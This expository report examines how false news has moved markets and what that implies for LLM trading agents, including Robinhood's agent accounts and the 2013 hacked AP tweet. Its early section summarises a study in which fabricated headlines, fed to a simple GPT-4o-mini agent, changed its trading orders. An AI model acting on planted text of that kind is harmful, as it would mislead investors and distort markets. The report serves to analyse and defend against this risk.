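# What market reactions to fake news predict about the manipulation of AI trading agents and advisers

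## How automated traders and AI agents turn news into orders

Manipulation by false information means publishing a false claim about a company, a market or the world so that people or machines will trade on it. The claim may appear in a press release, social-media post, picture or company filing. Planted content is the general name for such false or doctored material.

For a long time, fake news could move markets only by deceiving people. By April 2013, when a false tweet from the Associated Press's hijacked account caused US share prices to fall within minutes, trading firms had connected programs directly to news feeds, and these programs processed some news before any person read it. Newer programs use large language models (LLMs), which are systems trained on huge amounts of text to process and write prose. An LLM can turn a news story into an order to buy or sell. The danger that planted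 content poses to a market depends on how trading programs turn text into orders, how many of these programs there are, and how much money they control.

### Orders, liquidity and short selling

Most shares trade through an order book, an exchange's running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the cheapest sellers of a share want $50.02 for 300 shares, the next want $50.05 for 400, and the next $50.10 for 300. Someone who wants 1,000 shares at once has to take all three offers, paying about $50.06 a share on average. The cheapest remaining offer is then above $50.10, so the price has risen although nobody has learned anything new about the company. Traders call this rise the order's market impact. Liquidity is the ability to trade without moving the price much. In a more liquid share, thousands of shares might have been on offer at $50.02.

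Many of the offers in the order book come from market makers, firms that quote a price to buy and a slightly higher price to sell, and earn the difference. They lose money when they trade with someone who knows more than they do, so after surprising news they tend to widen the gap between their two prices or stop quoting. Liquidity then falls just as other traders rush to act. A false headline can move a price because some traders believe it and place orders, and also because market makers pull back while they cannot tell whether it is true.

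A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys them back to return to the lender. If the price falls from $50 to $45 in between, the short seller keeps $5 a share, less the borrowing fee. Short selling can make false bad news as profitable as false good news, even for someone who owned no shares.

### False information and spoofing

Spoofing also deceives other traders, but through the order book rather than through text. A spoofer enters orders intending to cancel them before they trade. A large buy order creates the appearance of demand, so other traders, many of them automated, raise their prices. The spoofer then sells to them and cancels the buy order.

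A spoofer therefore needs a trading account, whereas someone who plants false news needs only a place to publish. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a study of attacks on LLM trading agents, assume an attacker who can post text to public channels but has no capital, broker or market power. They exclude spoofing because it exploits the mechanics of an exchange rather than an agent's reasoning. This difference determines where a supervisor should look for evidence. An exchange's records show the whole spoof, from the false order to its cancellation. When someone plants false news, the records don't include the news itself, only the trades of the people and machines that reacted to it and perhaps a position that the manipulator took beforehand.

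### One headline, three readers

Take an honest case first. A newswire reports, correctly, that a regulator has approved a drugmaker's main product. The share stands at $50.

The oldest of the three systems is the news-reading algorithm. It receives news from a newswire in machine-readable form, often already tagged with the company's ticker (the short code under which its shares trade). The program looks for words on a list, such as "approves", or adds up the scores that its designers gave to positive and negative words. If the total passes a threshold, it sends an order, usually of a size that the designers also set in advance. The program has no representation of what a drug approval is, so it can trade on a listed word used in an unusual sense and may miss an approval reported in words that aren't on its list.

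An LLM trading agent takes in more and returns more. Wang and Saxena define the type with a short formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads

π(m, x) = (a, q, tp, sl).

Here π is the agent and m is a snapshot of the market: the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices, the trading volume, and technical indicators, which summarise recent price movements. The text x may include news, social-media posts, facts about the company's finances and analysts' commentary. The agent outputs an action a (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares q, and two exit prices. The position closes with a gain at the take-profit level tp, and a standing order sells automatically at the stop-loss level sl to cap a loss.

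For the drug approval, the output might be to buy 200 shares, take profit at $54 and stop the loss at $48. If the story turns out to be false and the price falls to $48, the stop order sells the shares without any person or model reading more news, so one false story can cause a wave of buying and then a wave of selling.

Such an agent is not hard to build. Wang and Saxena wrote one in 130 lines of Python that make a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. They gave it a trend-following strategy and $20,000 of buying power. They assume that nothing checks the text for accuracy before it reaches the model, and in their tests fabricated headlines often changed the agent's order.

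An AI adviser recommends trades but does not place orders. An investor asks a chatbot whether to buy the drugmaker's shares. The chatbot searches the web, or works from an article the investor has pasted in, and replies with a recommendation. The investor then decides whether to place the order through a brokerage app. If the investor instead passes the recommendation to another program that trades on it automatically, the arrangement behaves much like an LLM trading agent.

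| | News-reading algorithm | LLM trading agent | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from headline to order | Thousandths of a second or less | About a second to several minutes | Minutes to days |
| Sources | Machine-readable newswires, selected social-media accounts | News, social media, company data, commentary | Web search, the user's own material |
| Human check | Limits set in advance; nobody reviews each order | Approval of every trade, or of none, depending on the settings | The user places every order |
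| Capital at stake | A trading firm's money, up to its position limits | The money in the agent's account | Whatever the user can trade with |

The speed of LLM agents is less certain than the other entries. Wang and Saxena write that an agent "reasons in milliseconds", which is optimistic for a call to a model on a remote server. They note that earlier agents, which call a model many times for each decision, take minutes. The keyword programs trade first on either estimate. An LLM agent that checks the market a few seconds after the headline may find that the price has already jumped, and an agent that follows trends could treat the jump as evidence for the story.

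A person using an AI adviser can open the original article, wait a day or ask somebody else before trading. Nobody does this when an agent trades unattended. However, a broker can confine an agent to a small separate account, while an adviser's user may put a large part of their savings into the trade.

### Professional firms mostly keep AI away from the order

Figures for "AI in trading" often mix programs that place orders with programs that help people to read. A useful division comes from FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a February review in which the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry-led body for wholesale markets, drew on discussions with its members. The board distinguishes:

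- support tools, which draft research reports or extract the details of a trade from a chat, and typically do not touch the market
- input modules, which forecast prices, volumes or liquidity and pass the results to a conventional trading program; practitioners mention this use most often
- system logic, where AI chooses the exchange, splits up a large order or, at the experimental end, acts on a person's behalf.

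Automation is long established in these markets, and many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. But as FMSB understood it, firms did not use generative AI, which includes LLMs, in direct trading applications, and no market-facing AI ran with full autonomy. Separate controls also apply before a model's order reaches the exchange. Price collars block orders too far from the current price, and caps restrict the size of an order or a position. These controls limit how large a mistake can become but do not check whether the news behind the order is true.

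Planted content can reach the market even through a support tool, because an analyst may trade on an AI summary of a false story. The story can also affect a sentiment score that feeds an input module and, through it, an algorithm that contains no AI. But FMSB's finding suggests that, in wholesale markets, a person or a conventional program with its own limits still stands between the language model and the order.

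FMSB's members are the firms whose practices it describes, so its review warrants some caution. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she added that this could change quickly. She cites the FMSB review for her statement about current use, so it is not independent evidence.

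Better evidence arrived on 26 October, with the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank conducted jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, including its questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The share shrinks quickly as the agents gain freedom to act:

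- 80% used agents to support human decisions
- 46% had systems that could carry out actions within predefined rules
- 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions
- 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two firms. The 46% is easy to misread because an "action" in a bank or an insurer can be anything from updating a record to sending a message. At most 9% of firms expected agents to carry out trades, even counting plans for the coming year. The same maximum applied to other sensitive tasks, such as starting payments or approving decisions about customers. The firms reported on themselves, and the regulators present the results as evidence about the participants, not the whole sector.

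Other figures are consistent with this. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), lists 836 uses of AI. Ten were in algorithmic trading, three in high-frequency trading and two in automated investment advice, together less than 2% of the total. About 5% of all uses ran with high autonomy. These counts are a poor guide to how much money AI handles, because one trading system can handle more money than a hundred drafting assistants. In April, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) put the share of financial firms experimenting with agentic AI at 52%, with efficiency as the main gain so far. That figure covers experiments with agents of all kinds, so it does not measure automated trading.

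JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report of 13 November. A week later, St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026), in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that professional traders expected to keep their work for a while, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. These traders have an interest in that answer, but for now it agrees with the survey.

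### Retail brokers have opened the door

Small investors can already go further than most banks. On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026), a US broker that serves mainly individuals, began to let customers connect AI agents of their choice to a dedicated real-money account. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use outside services. In the first version, agents could trade only shares. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* lists Claude, ChatGPT and Grok among the compatible platforms. An agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the dedicated one. In one sample request, the customer asks the agent to weigh "news, social sentiment, and recent quotes" on a share, which combines text and market data as Wang and Saxena's formula does.

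Customers decide how much to check an agent's trades. They can tell a connected agent to act without asking, and it will then place orders without confirmation. In September Robinhood also announced agents inside its own app, for which trade approvals are on by default, according to its product page, *Put institutional power to work*. Approval offers limited protection against planted content, because a customer reviewing a proposed order sees the share, price and quantity, which reveal little about whether the story behind the order is true. Robinhood says in its terms for connected agents that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit them, although its support staff can review afterwards what an agent did.

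Customers have taken up the offer quickly, from a low base. The Information reported that they had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. By 29 September Robinhood (2026) counted over 150,000 customers with such accounts, or roughly one in 185 if it still had about 27.7 million customers, as it did in early July. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said on the October earnings call that agentic accounts held more than $250 million (reproduced in Chinese in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). Agents therefore had access to about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that Robinhood held for customers.

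Dividing the $250 million in assets by the September number of customers gives an average of about $1,700 each. The true average is probably lower, since more people will have joined in October. The agent in Wang and Saxena's experiments had about twelve times as much to spend. The $250 million is an upper limit on what these agents could trade without approval, because it includes the accounts of customers who confirm every order.

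Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed Robinhood, according to Wang and Saxena, who give no customer numbers for either. These retail launches explain why Wang and Saxena's paper opens with LLM agents trading real capital, while FMSB found no generative AI in direct trading. FMSB was describing wholesale markets, three months before Robinhood's launch.

AI advisers are much harder to count. The surveys of regulated firms cover only the firms' own services, such as the 86 chatbots on ESMA's list or the automated customer communications that 16% of the British respondents had in place. They leave out general-purpose chatbots that answer questions about shares. The FCA expects people to rely more on such help, and in July it called for tougher rules because "AI will reshape consumer financial journeys", according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*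 (2026). Brokers can't distinguish an order that a person places after consulting a chatbot from any other order. Such orders could make up a considerably larger share of trading than agents' orders, since they require no special account, but estimating that share would require asking investors what they do.

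## Reconstructing a fake-news shock: the hacked Associated Press tweet of 2013

On Tuesday 23 April 2013, hackers took over the main Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, and posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. US share prices fell by almost 1% in about two minutes, then recovered nearly as fast after AP journalists denied the report. Exchange records give a good picture of how prices moved, but nobody has publicly established who sold first. The common claim that automated trading caused the crash is therefore less certain than it sounds.

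### From the hijacked account to the recovery

The attack began with a phishing email, which tries to trick people into giving away passwords or installing malicious software. AP staff received the "impressively disguised" email less than an hour before the tweet, one of the agency's reporters said in DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility the same day. The group had taken over the accounts of two CBS programmes the day before, according to eWeek's *AP News Service Hacked, Fake Tweet Says White House Attacked*, so traders already had some reason to distrust surprising tweets from news organisations.

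The false tweet appeared at 13:07:50 Eastern time, according to *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016), a study of the day's trading. The account had nearly two million followers. The tweet also reached investors through Bloomberg's data terminals, which had begun to carry selected Twitter posts less than three weeks earlier (The New York Times, *Twitter Speaks, Markets Listen and Fears Rise*, 2013).

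The market reacted after a delay, and accounts of its length differ. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market-data firm Nanex, told Fortune that high-frequency traders (firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second) first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet (Gandel 2013, *Tweet Retreat*). The charts behind a blog post, *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, show the sell-off starting only after about two minutes. Both could be right if a few early sales came well before the steep part of the fall.

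By 13:10 the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, had dropped 0.95%, from about 1,578 to 1,563.03. Bloomberg reported these figures that afternoon in *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013). Baldauf and Mollner measured a fall of 0.97% in SPY, a large fund that tracks the index. That fall took just over two minutes and exceeded the 0.85% gap between SPY's highest and lowest prices on an average day that year. Trading in SPY on the Nasdaq exchange ran at 37 times its earlier rate. Investors bought US government bonds and yen, both common refuges in a crisis.

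The first clear denials came a little over two minutes after the false tweet, from an AP writer at 13:10:02 and a reporter in the White House basement at 13:10:06. According to *Hoax tweet tests firms that filter social media for Wall Street* (Vlastelica, 2013), Dataminr, a firm that scans Twitter for investors, warned its clients at 13:11 that someone had probably hacked the account, but prices were already rising by then. At the White House, AP's correspondent told reporters waiting for the daily briefing that the messages were false, and the press secretary said he had just been with the president, who was fine (reported by Crabtree, 2013, among others).

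The S&P 500 regained its losses within three minutes, according to Bloomberg. *tweeting triggers turmoil* (2013) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had recovered fully by 13:17. An early Reuters story, *Wall Street cuts gains, then bounces back after bogus tweet* (Valetkevitch, 2013), said the fall and recovery took "about five seconds", which the exchange data rule out. Estimates of the Dow's fall range from 142 to 150 points, and Bloomberg's is about 145. These small differences probably reflect different starting prices.

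Sources also disagree on how long the tweet stayed up. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) gives 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets before Twitter suspended the account, while ASIS's *Hack of AP Twitter Account Falsely Said that the White House Had* (2013) quotes CNBC as giving four minutes. If ABC's timing is right, prices had started to recover before the suspension, so the denials must have mattered more than the removal.

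### Did algorithms sell first?

Many traders blamed machines within hours. Rick Fier, a director of equity trading, told Bloomberg that no human had believed the story and that only computers would react to it. Jonathan Corpina, who worked on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, thought that programs reading headlines might have started the selling, and that other programs had joined in or cancelled their buy orders.

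Two weeks later, Rogow (2013) wrote in the Wall Street Journal article *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* that a news-reading algorithm had set off the fall by matching combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". But regulators had not identified any firm, and Rogow relied on programmers and traders who explained how such a program would work. They thought a small firm could have set off the fall if its orders were large enough to start a decline, because momentum programs, which sell what is already falling, would then have deepened it. One programmer told him that any computer science student could have written the keyword program in less than a day.

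This is good evidence that a keyword program *could* have started the fall, but it doesn't show that one did. Rogow also found firms whose programs had not traded on the tweet. These programs compared it with other verified sources, the locations of related tweets and movements in the wider market, and stopped trading automatically when nothing confirmed it. *Last week's fake AP tweet should not hurt high frequency trading's reputation* (Gravrand, 2013) notes that Flyberry Capital, which traded futures at high speed around news, did not trade on the tweet either, because it had too little data to model a trade.

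Hunsader drew the opposite conclusion from the 15-second lag. Most trading programs respond within thousandths of a second, and most of those that use news handle only specific events such as the monthly jobs figures. He therefore thought people had sold first and machines had followed the falling price. Floor traders in Chicago did sell S&P futures (contracts whose value follows the index) and buy bond futures because of the tweet, according to CNBC's *Markets Sink Briefly on Fake AP Terror Tweet* (2013). An analytics executive at Thomson Reuters told The New York Times that he had no doubt humans were reacting, though he thought electronic trading had made the fall worse.

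Showing that people sold *before* any machine did is harder. A program that waited for a second source, or counted retweets, could also have taken 15 seconds. The timing is also uncertain, because Baldauf and Mollner could not align the timestamps of Twitter and the Toronto Stock Exchange exactly and began their analysis ten seconds before the tweet to be safe. A ten-second error would matter a good deal to an argument that depends on a 15-second gap.

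In a third account, who sold first hardly matters because market makers withdrew and left very few buyers. Businessweek's *how many hft firms actually use twitter* (2013), reposted on the trading site MQL5, described a consensus that a handful of algorithms had sold and high-frequency firms had then backed out. It included a Nanex chart of the vanishing liquidity. Manoj Narang of the high-frequency firm Tradeworx told Businessweek that when offers thin out, "it takes very little volume to move the market in a big way". He had told his own traders to cut back their orders. According to The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013), a gold trader in New York pulled all his bids and offers as soon as the price began moving oddly.

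Hunsader told Fortune that 20% of the market's trading volume had disappeared in 20 seconds. He presumably meant the volume on offer, since the number of shares traded rose sharply.

The best test of this account uses records from the Toronto exchange, which identify the brokers on both sides of most trades. Baldauf and Mollner ranked the brokers by speed, based on the brokers' behaviour that morning, and compared how much each traded through offers already waiting in the order book. In the first moments, up to 13:08:10, the faster brokers did less of this trading than before, relative to the slower ones, because their clients had cancelled their outdated offers while slower market makers still traded at the old prices. From then until 13:10, the faster brokers did much more of this trading than the slower ones, at the new prices.

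So in Toronto the fastest market makers withdrew for well under a minute and then returned. Each broker in the data may represent many clients, and the study covers liquidity suppliers, so it can't be used to identify the first seller. But it is the only one of these accounts based on a full record of trades.

Narang's remark about "very little volume" may describe the start of the fall, but not the whole episode. More than 620,000 E-mini contracts, the most popular S&P futures, traded between 13:09 and 13:12, according to The Fiscal Times. Each contract represented about $78,000 of shares, so the total was nearly $50 billion, although the three minutes include part of the rebound. Vlastelica and the Bloomberg reporters noted that stop-loss orders supplied some of the selling.

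In *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, the media scholars Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford argued that the speed of the crash and the secrecy of the algorithms make causal claims difficult. They analysed commentaries on the crash, not trades, so the paper can't establish the order of events. In R&D World's *With One False Tweet, Computer-based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (2015), Karppi argued that the algorithms had worked as designed and that it was a mistake to call the event a system failure.

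There is strong evidence that both people and machines sold, and that market makers briefly pulled back. The claim that a news-reading algorithm sold first rests mostly on the opinions of people who knew how such programs worked. Anyone who cites the tweet as a precedent for AI trading agents should distinguish that claim from the better-supported ones.

### Investigations and criminal charges

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, examined 28 futures contracts over the five minutes before and after the hack, looking for unusual trades and for anyone who had profited, The New York Times reported. At a public meeting a week after the tweet, the commission's chairman cited the episode as a reason to finish a consultation on risk controls for automated trading and a rule that would let the CFTC see who owned and controlled each futures account (Gensler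 (2013), in *Statement of Chairman Gary Gensler before the Technology Advisory Committee*). An investigator would need that account information after a shock like this one. The commission published the consultation, but it does not appear to have published any finding on who traded on the tweet.

In March 2016, almost three years after the tweet, US prosecutors made public a criminal complaint against Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar, two alleged members of the Syrian Electronic Army. The authorities believed both men were in Syria, and the FBI offered $100,000 for information leading to their arrest. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* lists alleged offences including a hoax about a terrorist attack and unauthorised access to computers. The department referred only to "a prominent media organization", which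 CTV News' *US indicts 3 members of Syrian Electronic Army for hacking* identified as the AP.

The listed charges against Agha and Dardar do not include market manipulation. Prosecutors described a political campaign in support of the Syrian government, and the group's alleged profits came from extorting hacked businesses. A third man, Peter Romar, later appeared in a US court on charges related to that extortion, not the tweet. On the public record, the best-known case of planted content moving a market may not have been an attempt to make money from the market.

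### Why "$136 billion lost" is a poor measure of harm

The famous figure of about $136 billion comes from applying the S&P 500's 0.95% drop to the combined value of its companies, roughly $14 trillion. Other outlets gave different totals: Reuters used $140 billion, WatersTechnology's *Post 'Hash Crash,' Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* has $121 billion, and the Scientific American blog post *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf* has $200 billion. The New York Post's $42 billion, which iMediaEthics quoted, accompanied a figure for the Dow and probably covers only that index's 30 companies.

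All of these are paper losses, because most owners did not sell their shares while the price was down. Someone who kept $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund had about $99,050 at 13:10 and about $100,000 again a few minutes later. Only people who sold during the fall and did not buy back at the same price or lower took a real loss, and buyers could gain what those sellers lost. Fier said he had bought some stock at good prices during the drop.

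Realised losses were probably a very small fraction of $136 billion, even including those on shares, options and currencies. An E-mini contract gains or loses $50 for each index point, and its price fell by about 16 points. If all 620,000 contracts traded between 13:09 and 13:12 had changed hands at the lowest price, the sellers would have given up about $500 million compared with the price before the tweet. The true figure for those contracts must be much lower, because most of them traded above the low.

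The losses fell on people such as investors with stop-loss orders, who sold automatically near the bottom and then either stayed out or paid more to get back in. *I Survived the Flash Crash of '13*, a commentary from the time, reported that exchanges were apparently letting those sales stand. Currency traders had the same experience, according to ForexLive (2013). Traders who use borrowed money are also exposed, because a broker can close their positions when prices move against them, whether or not they believe the news. Nobody seems to have counted these forced sales.

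Slower market makers in Toronto bought at outdated prices, but those who held on through the rebound could have recovered their money. Hunsader thought that mutual funds, which fill large orders slowly, had suffered many small losses. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, gave no figures in *Meltdown Moments* (2013) but said that high-frequency traders had probably made money both as prices fell and as they recovered, while others "got caught, lost money and then couldn't get back in".

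### Why the fall was so sharp and so short

The source made the report credible. Earlier hoaxes had mostly come from new or anonymous accounts, but this one came from a news agency's verified Twitter account. Gautam Dhingra, a hedge fund manager, told Reuters that the market would not have fallen 100 points if he had sent the tweet himself.

The claim was also grave enough that waiting seemed risky. An attack on the president would affect almost every share at once, and two bombs had killed people at the Boston Marathon the week before. A trader who sold on a false report might lose 1%, while one who waited during a real attack might lose far more. Selling first could therefore be reasonable even for someone who doubted the story.

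Brokers and their customers watched the same feeds, so they saw the tweet and acted on it together, and then saw the denials within seconds of each other. One broker in Chicago described all the phones lighting up as customers called for confirmation. Some traders grew suspicious before the denials, because the television channels on the trading floor were showing nothing about an explosion. Programs that looked for a second source had the same advantage. The simple LLM agent that Wang and Saxena built would not have had it, because it takes its news as given.

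Finally, the report was unusually easy to disprove. It concerned the White House, which was full of journalists in the middle of a working day, and the Associated Press could deny it at once. The Week's *How Twitter fueled a market swoon* quotes a columnist who argued that a claim harder to discredit could have done much more damage. Corpina, on the exchange floor, checked the report by phoning a client who worked two blocks from the White House. The client was looking at the building and told him that nothing was going on.

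## Comparing fake press releases, hijacked accounts and false headlines

A false claim about a company's accounts, or about what a president is considering, can take longer to disprove than a false report of an explosion at the White House. Among six other cases between 2000 and 2025, the most severe more than halved a company's share price in 16 minutes, while the mildest coincided with a dip of about 0.3% in the US market. The largest percentage moves followed claims that few traders expected and that, if true, would have greatly changed the value of a single asset. Prices usually reversed when someone with authority denied the story, which took from about eight minutes to an hour.

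### Fake press releases

Companies often announce news through press-release wires, which distribute the releases to news organisations and investors. Mark Jakob, aged 23, had recently worked for one such wire, Internet Wire. In August 2000 he sold short 3,000 shares of Emulex, a Californian maker of data-storage networking equipment, at an average of $80 each. The price then rose above $113, leaving him with a paper loss of more than $97,000. On 24 August he emailed Internet Wire a press release that seemed to come from Emulex.

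The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, sued Jakob within a week, and its *Litigation Release No. 16671* (2000) gives the timetable. Internet Wire issued Jakob's fake press release at 9:30 on 25 August. It claimed that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounting, that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate a profit as a loss. At 10:13 a news service put some of this into a headline. Over the next 16 minutes Emulex's share price fell 59%, from $103.94 to $43.00, and 2.3 million shares were traded. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told the exchange that the release was false. When trading resumed later that day, the shares recovered and closed at $105.75.

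The release had therefore been public for 43 minutes before the crash. At 10:13 the price was about 8% below the previous day's level, so a few traders may have acted on the release itself. Most of the fall came after the headline.

Jakob profited from both the fall in the share price and its recovery. He closed his short position just before the halt, for a profit of more than $54,000. Minutes later he bought 3,500 shares, which he sold the next trading day for a gain of more than $186,000. About three-quarters of his profit came from the recovery, so an investigator who looked only for short sellers would have missed most of it. He pleaded guilty and received 44 months in prison, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001). A judge also ordered him to give up about $353,000, including interest and the losses he had avoided, and to pay a penalty of $102,642.

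At 16:05 on 22 November 2016, a forger posing as Vinci, a large French construction group, emailed Bloomberg and other news agencies directly. The forger claimed that an internal audit had found billions of euros in improper accounting, that Vinci would report losses, and that it had dismissed its finance director. Bloomberg's "speed desk" in Paris, which turns press releases into instant headlines, began publishing about a minute later. Vinci's shares fell 18.28% in the following eight minutes, according to the *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2019), a ruling by the AMF, the French markets regulator.

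Bloomberg argued that nothing in the email's appearance showed it was fake. The layout was neat, the spelling was correct, and the names of Vinci's executives, auditors and spokesman were real. The AMF replied that the journalists had gone by the general look of the document and could not have relied on those details, because one minute was too short to read all 590 words, let alone check the names.

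At 16:08 a Bloomberg journalist who used to cover Vinci warned colleagues that Bloomberg had received a fake Vinci release in 2014. He then noticed that the web domain in the new release did not belong to Vinci. Bloomberg reached Vinci's spokesman at 16:10, and between 16:14 and 16:16 it deleted its headlines and published corrections.

Bloomberg already had software that flagged emails from unknown senders, a simple provenance check. But the software recognised only eight of the 40 companies in France's main share index, and Vinci was not one of them. Genuine releases from the other 32 triggered the same warning as a forgery. People soon learn to ignore such warnings, and a journalist could dismiss this one with a single click.

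The AMF fined Bloomberg €5 million because it should have known that the information was false, although the regulator found no sign that the company had profited or meant to deceive anyone. A Paris court cut the fine to €3 million in 2021 because Bloomberg had corrected itself quickly (Bloomberg (2021)). France's highest court upheld the lower fine in February 2024 (*Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024)). Nobody had identified or prosecuted the forgers as of March 2021, according to a letter supporting Bloomberg from the US Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP (2021)).

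A third forger also used a press-release wire, but to move the price of a cryptocurrency. At 9:30 on 13 September 2021, GlobeNewswire distributed an announcement that Walmart would let customers pay with Litecoin, then the 16th-largest cryptocurrency. The wire service later blamed a "fraudulent user account", according to Fox Business' *GlobeNewswire blames Walmart-Litecoin fakery on 'fraudulent user account'*. The story was believable because Walmart had recently advertised for someone to develop a digital-currency strategy (Case and Hajric, 2021), and a verified Twitter account for Litecoin news linked to it. Litecoin rose 33%, peaking at $233.44, according to Fox Business' *Litecoin tumbles on fake Walmart press release* (2021). Walmart (2021) denied any relationship with Litecoin within an hour of the release, and Litecoin had lost the whole gain by early afternoon.

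The forger's identity was unknown at the time, and Case and Hajric explained why it might remain so. The SEC often finds a hoax's author by looking for well-timed share trades, but it has limited access to records of cryptocurrency trades. By contrast, police had arrested Jakob within six days.

### A fake picture and a hijacked regulator

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a Facebook user posted a picture of smoke beside a large building and claimed that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. Twitter accounts with millions of followers repeated the claim, including those of the Russian state broadcaster RT and the financial site ZeroHedge. An account called Bloomberg Feed also spread it. The account had no connection with Bloomberg but had a blue tick, which Twitter had begun to sell. Just after 10:00 the S&P 500 fell by about 0.3%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo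 of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). Kertscher wrote for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that the county fire department denied the story shortly before 10:30. The index quickly rebounded.

The link between the falsehood and the market move is less certain here than in the other cases. The index fell 0.26% in the four minutes after one prominent tweet, but Snopes (2023) said only that the photo "may have" caused a dip. A fall of 0.3% is small for an ordinary day. *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market* (Marcelo, 2023) reported that government bonds and gold rose at the same time, which fits a brief scare. A newsletter editor told Marcelo that algorithms trading on headlines were behind many such moves, but this was an opinion, as were most such claims about the AP tweet.

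Experts thought someone had probably made the picture with generative AI. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed to grass that merged into concrete and windows that did not match the real building. Nick Waters, of the investigative group Bellingcat, also noticed that nobody else had posted pictures, videos or eyewitness accounts. Checking for other accounts will stay useful for longer than looking for visual errors, because image generators can learn to avoid such errors, but a real explosion beside the Pentagon would still have many witnesses.

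At 16:11 on 9 January 2024, hackers used the SEC's own account on X (formerly Twitter) to announce falsely that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. Investors were waiting for the SEC's decision on these funds, which people could buy through an ordinary brokerage account. The hackers had taken control of the phone number linked to the X account and reset the password. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, had been off since July 2023 because SEC staff had had trouble logging in (SEC (2024)).

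The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, denied the report from his own account at 16:26, and his staff posted a correction on the hijacked account at 16:42. Bitcoin had risen 2.7%, from about $46,730 to just under $48,000. After the denial it dropped to around $45,200, according to Fortune's *Alabama man pleads guilty to role in SEC social media account hack* (2025). The SEC did approve the funds the next day.

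Eric Council Jr., who had used a fake identity card to take over the phone number, received 14 months in prison. He also had to forfeit $50,000, according to The Record's *Hack of SEC social media account earns 14-month prison sentence*. The Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months* describes unnamed accomplices who posted the false announcement and paid him in bitcoin. Prosecutors said the group aimed to manipulate the value of bitcoin (Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*). The public record does not show how much, if anything, its members made by trading on the post.

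### The tariff headline: an error, as far as anyone knows

The largest of these moves in dollars may not have involved a forger. On Monday 7 April 2025, share prices were falling steeply because of tariffs President Donald Trump had announced the week before. At about 8:30, a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide what he was going to decide. Nearly two hours later, a headline on X misquoted him as saying that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

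CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) reconstructed what came next:

- 10:11: Hammer Capital, an anonymous account with about 1,000 followers, posted the earliest version that CNN found.
- 10:12: Traders cheered on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange as prices surged.
- 10:13: Walter Bloomberg, an account with more than 800,000 followers and no connection with Bloomberg, repeated the headline.
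- 10:15: Presenters on the business channel CNBC, who had been searching for the cause of the surge, read it on air.
- 10:19: Reuters sent out an alert that cited CNBC.

The White House rejected the tariff-pause story after about 20 minutes, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets*. Poynter, a journalism institute, reported that CNBC later admitted it had shown unconfirmed information while "chasing the news of the market moves". The presenters had treated the jump in prices as a reason to take the headline seriously, although the headline may have caused the jump.

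The S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of that gain, according to Fortune (2025). The rise probably exaggerates the headline's effect, since shares were already recovering from the morning's lows. The drop afterwards may be a better measure of that effect. The Dow went from a gain of more than 800 points to a loss of 629, a fall of nearly 4% with the index at roughly 39,000.

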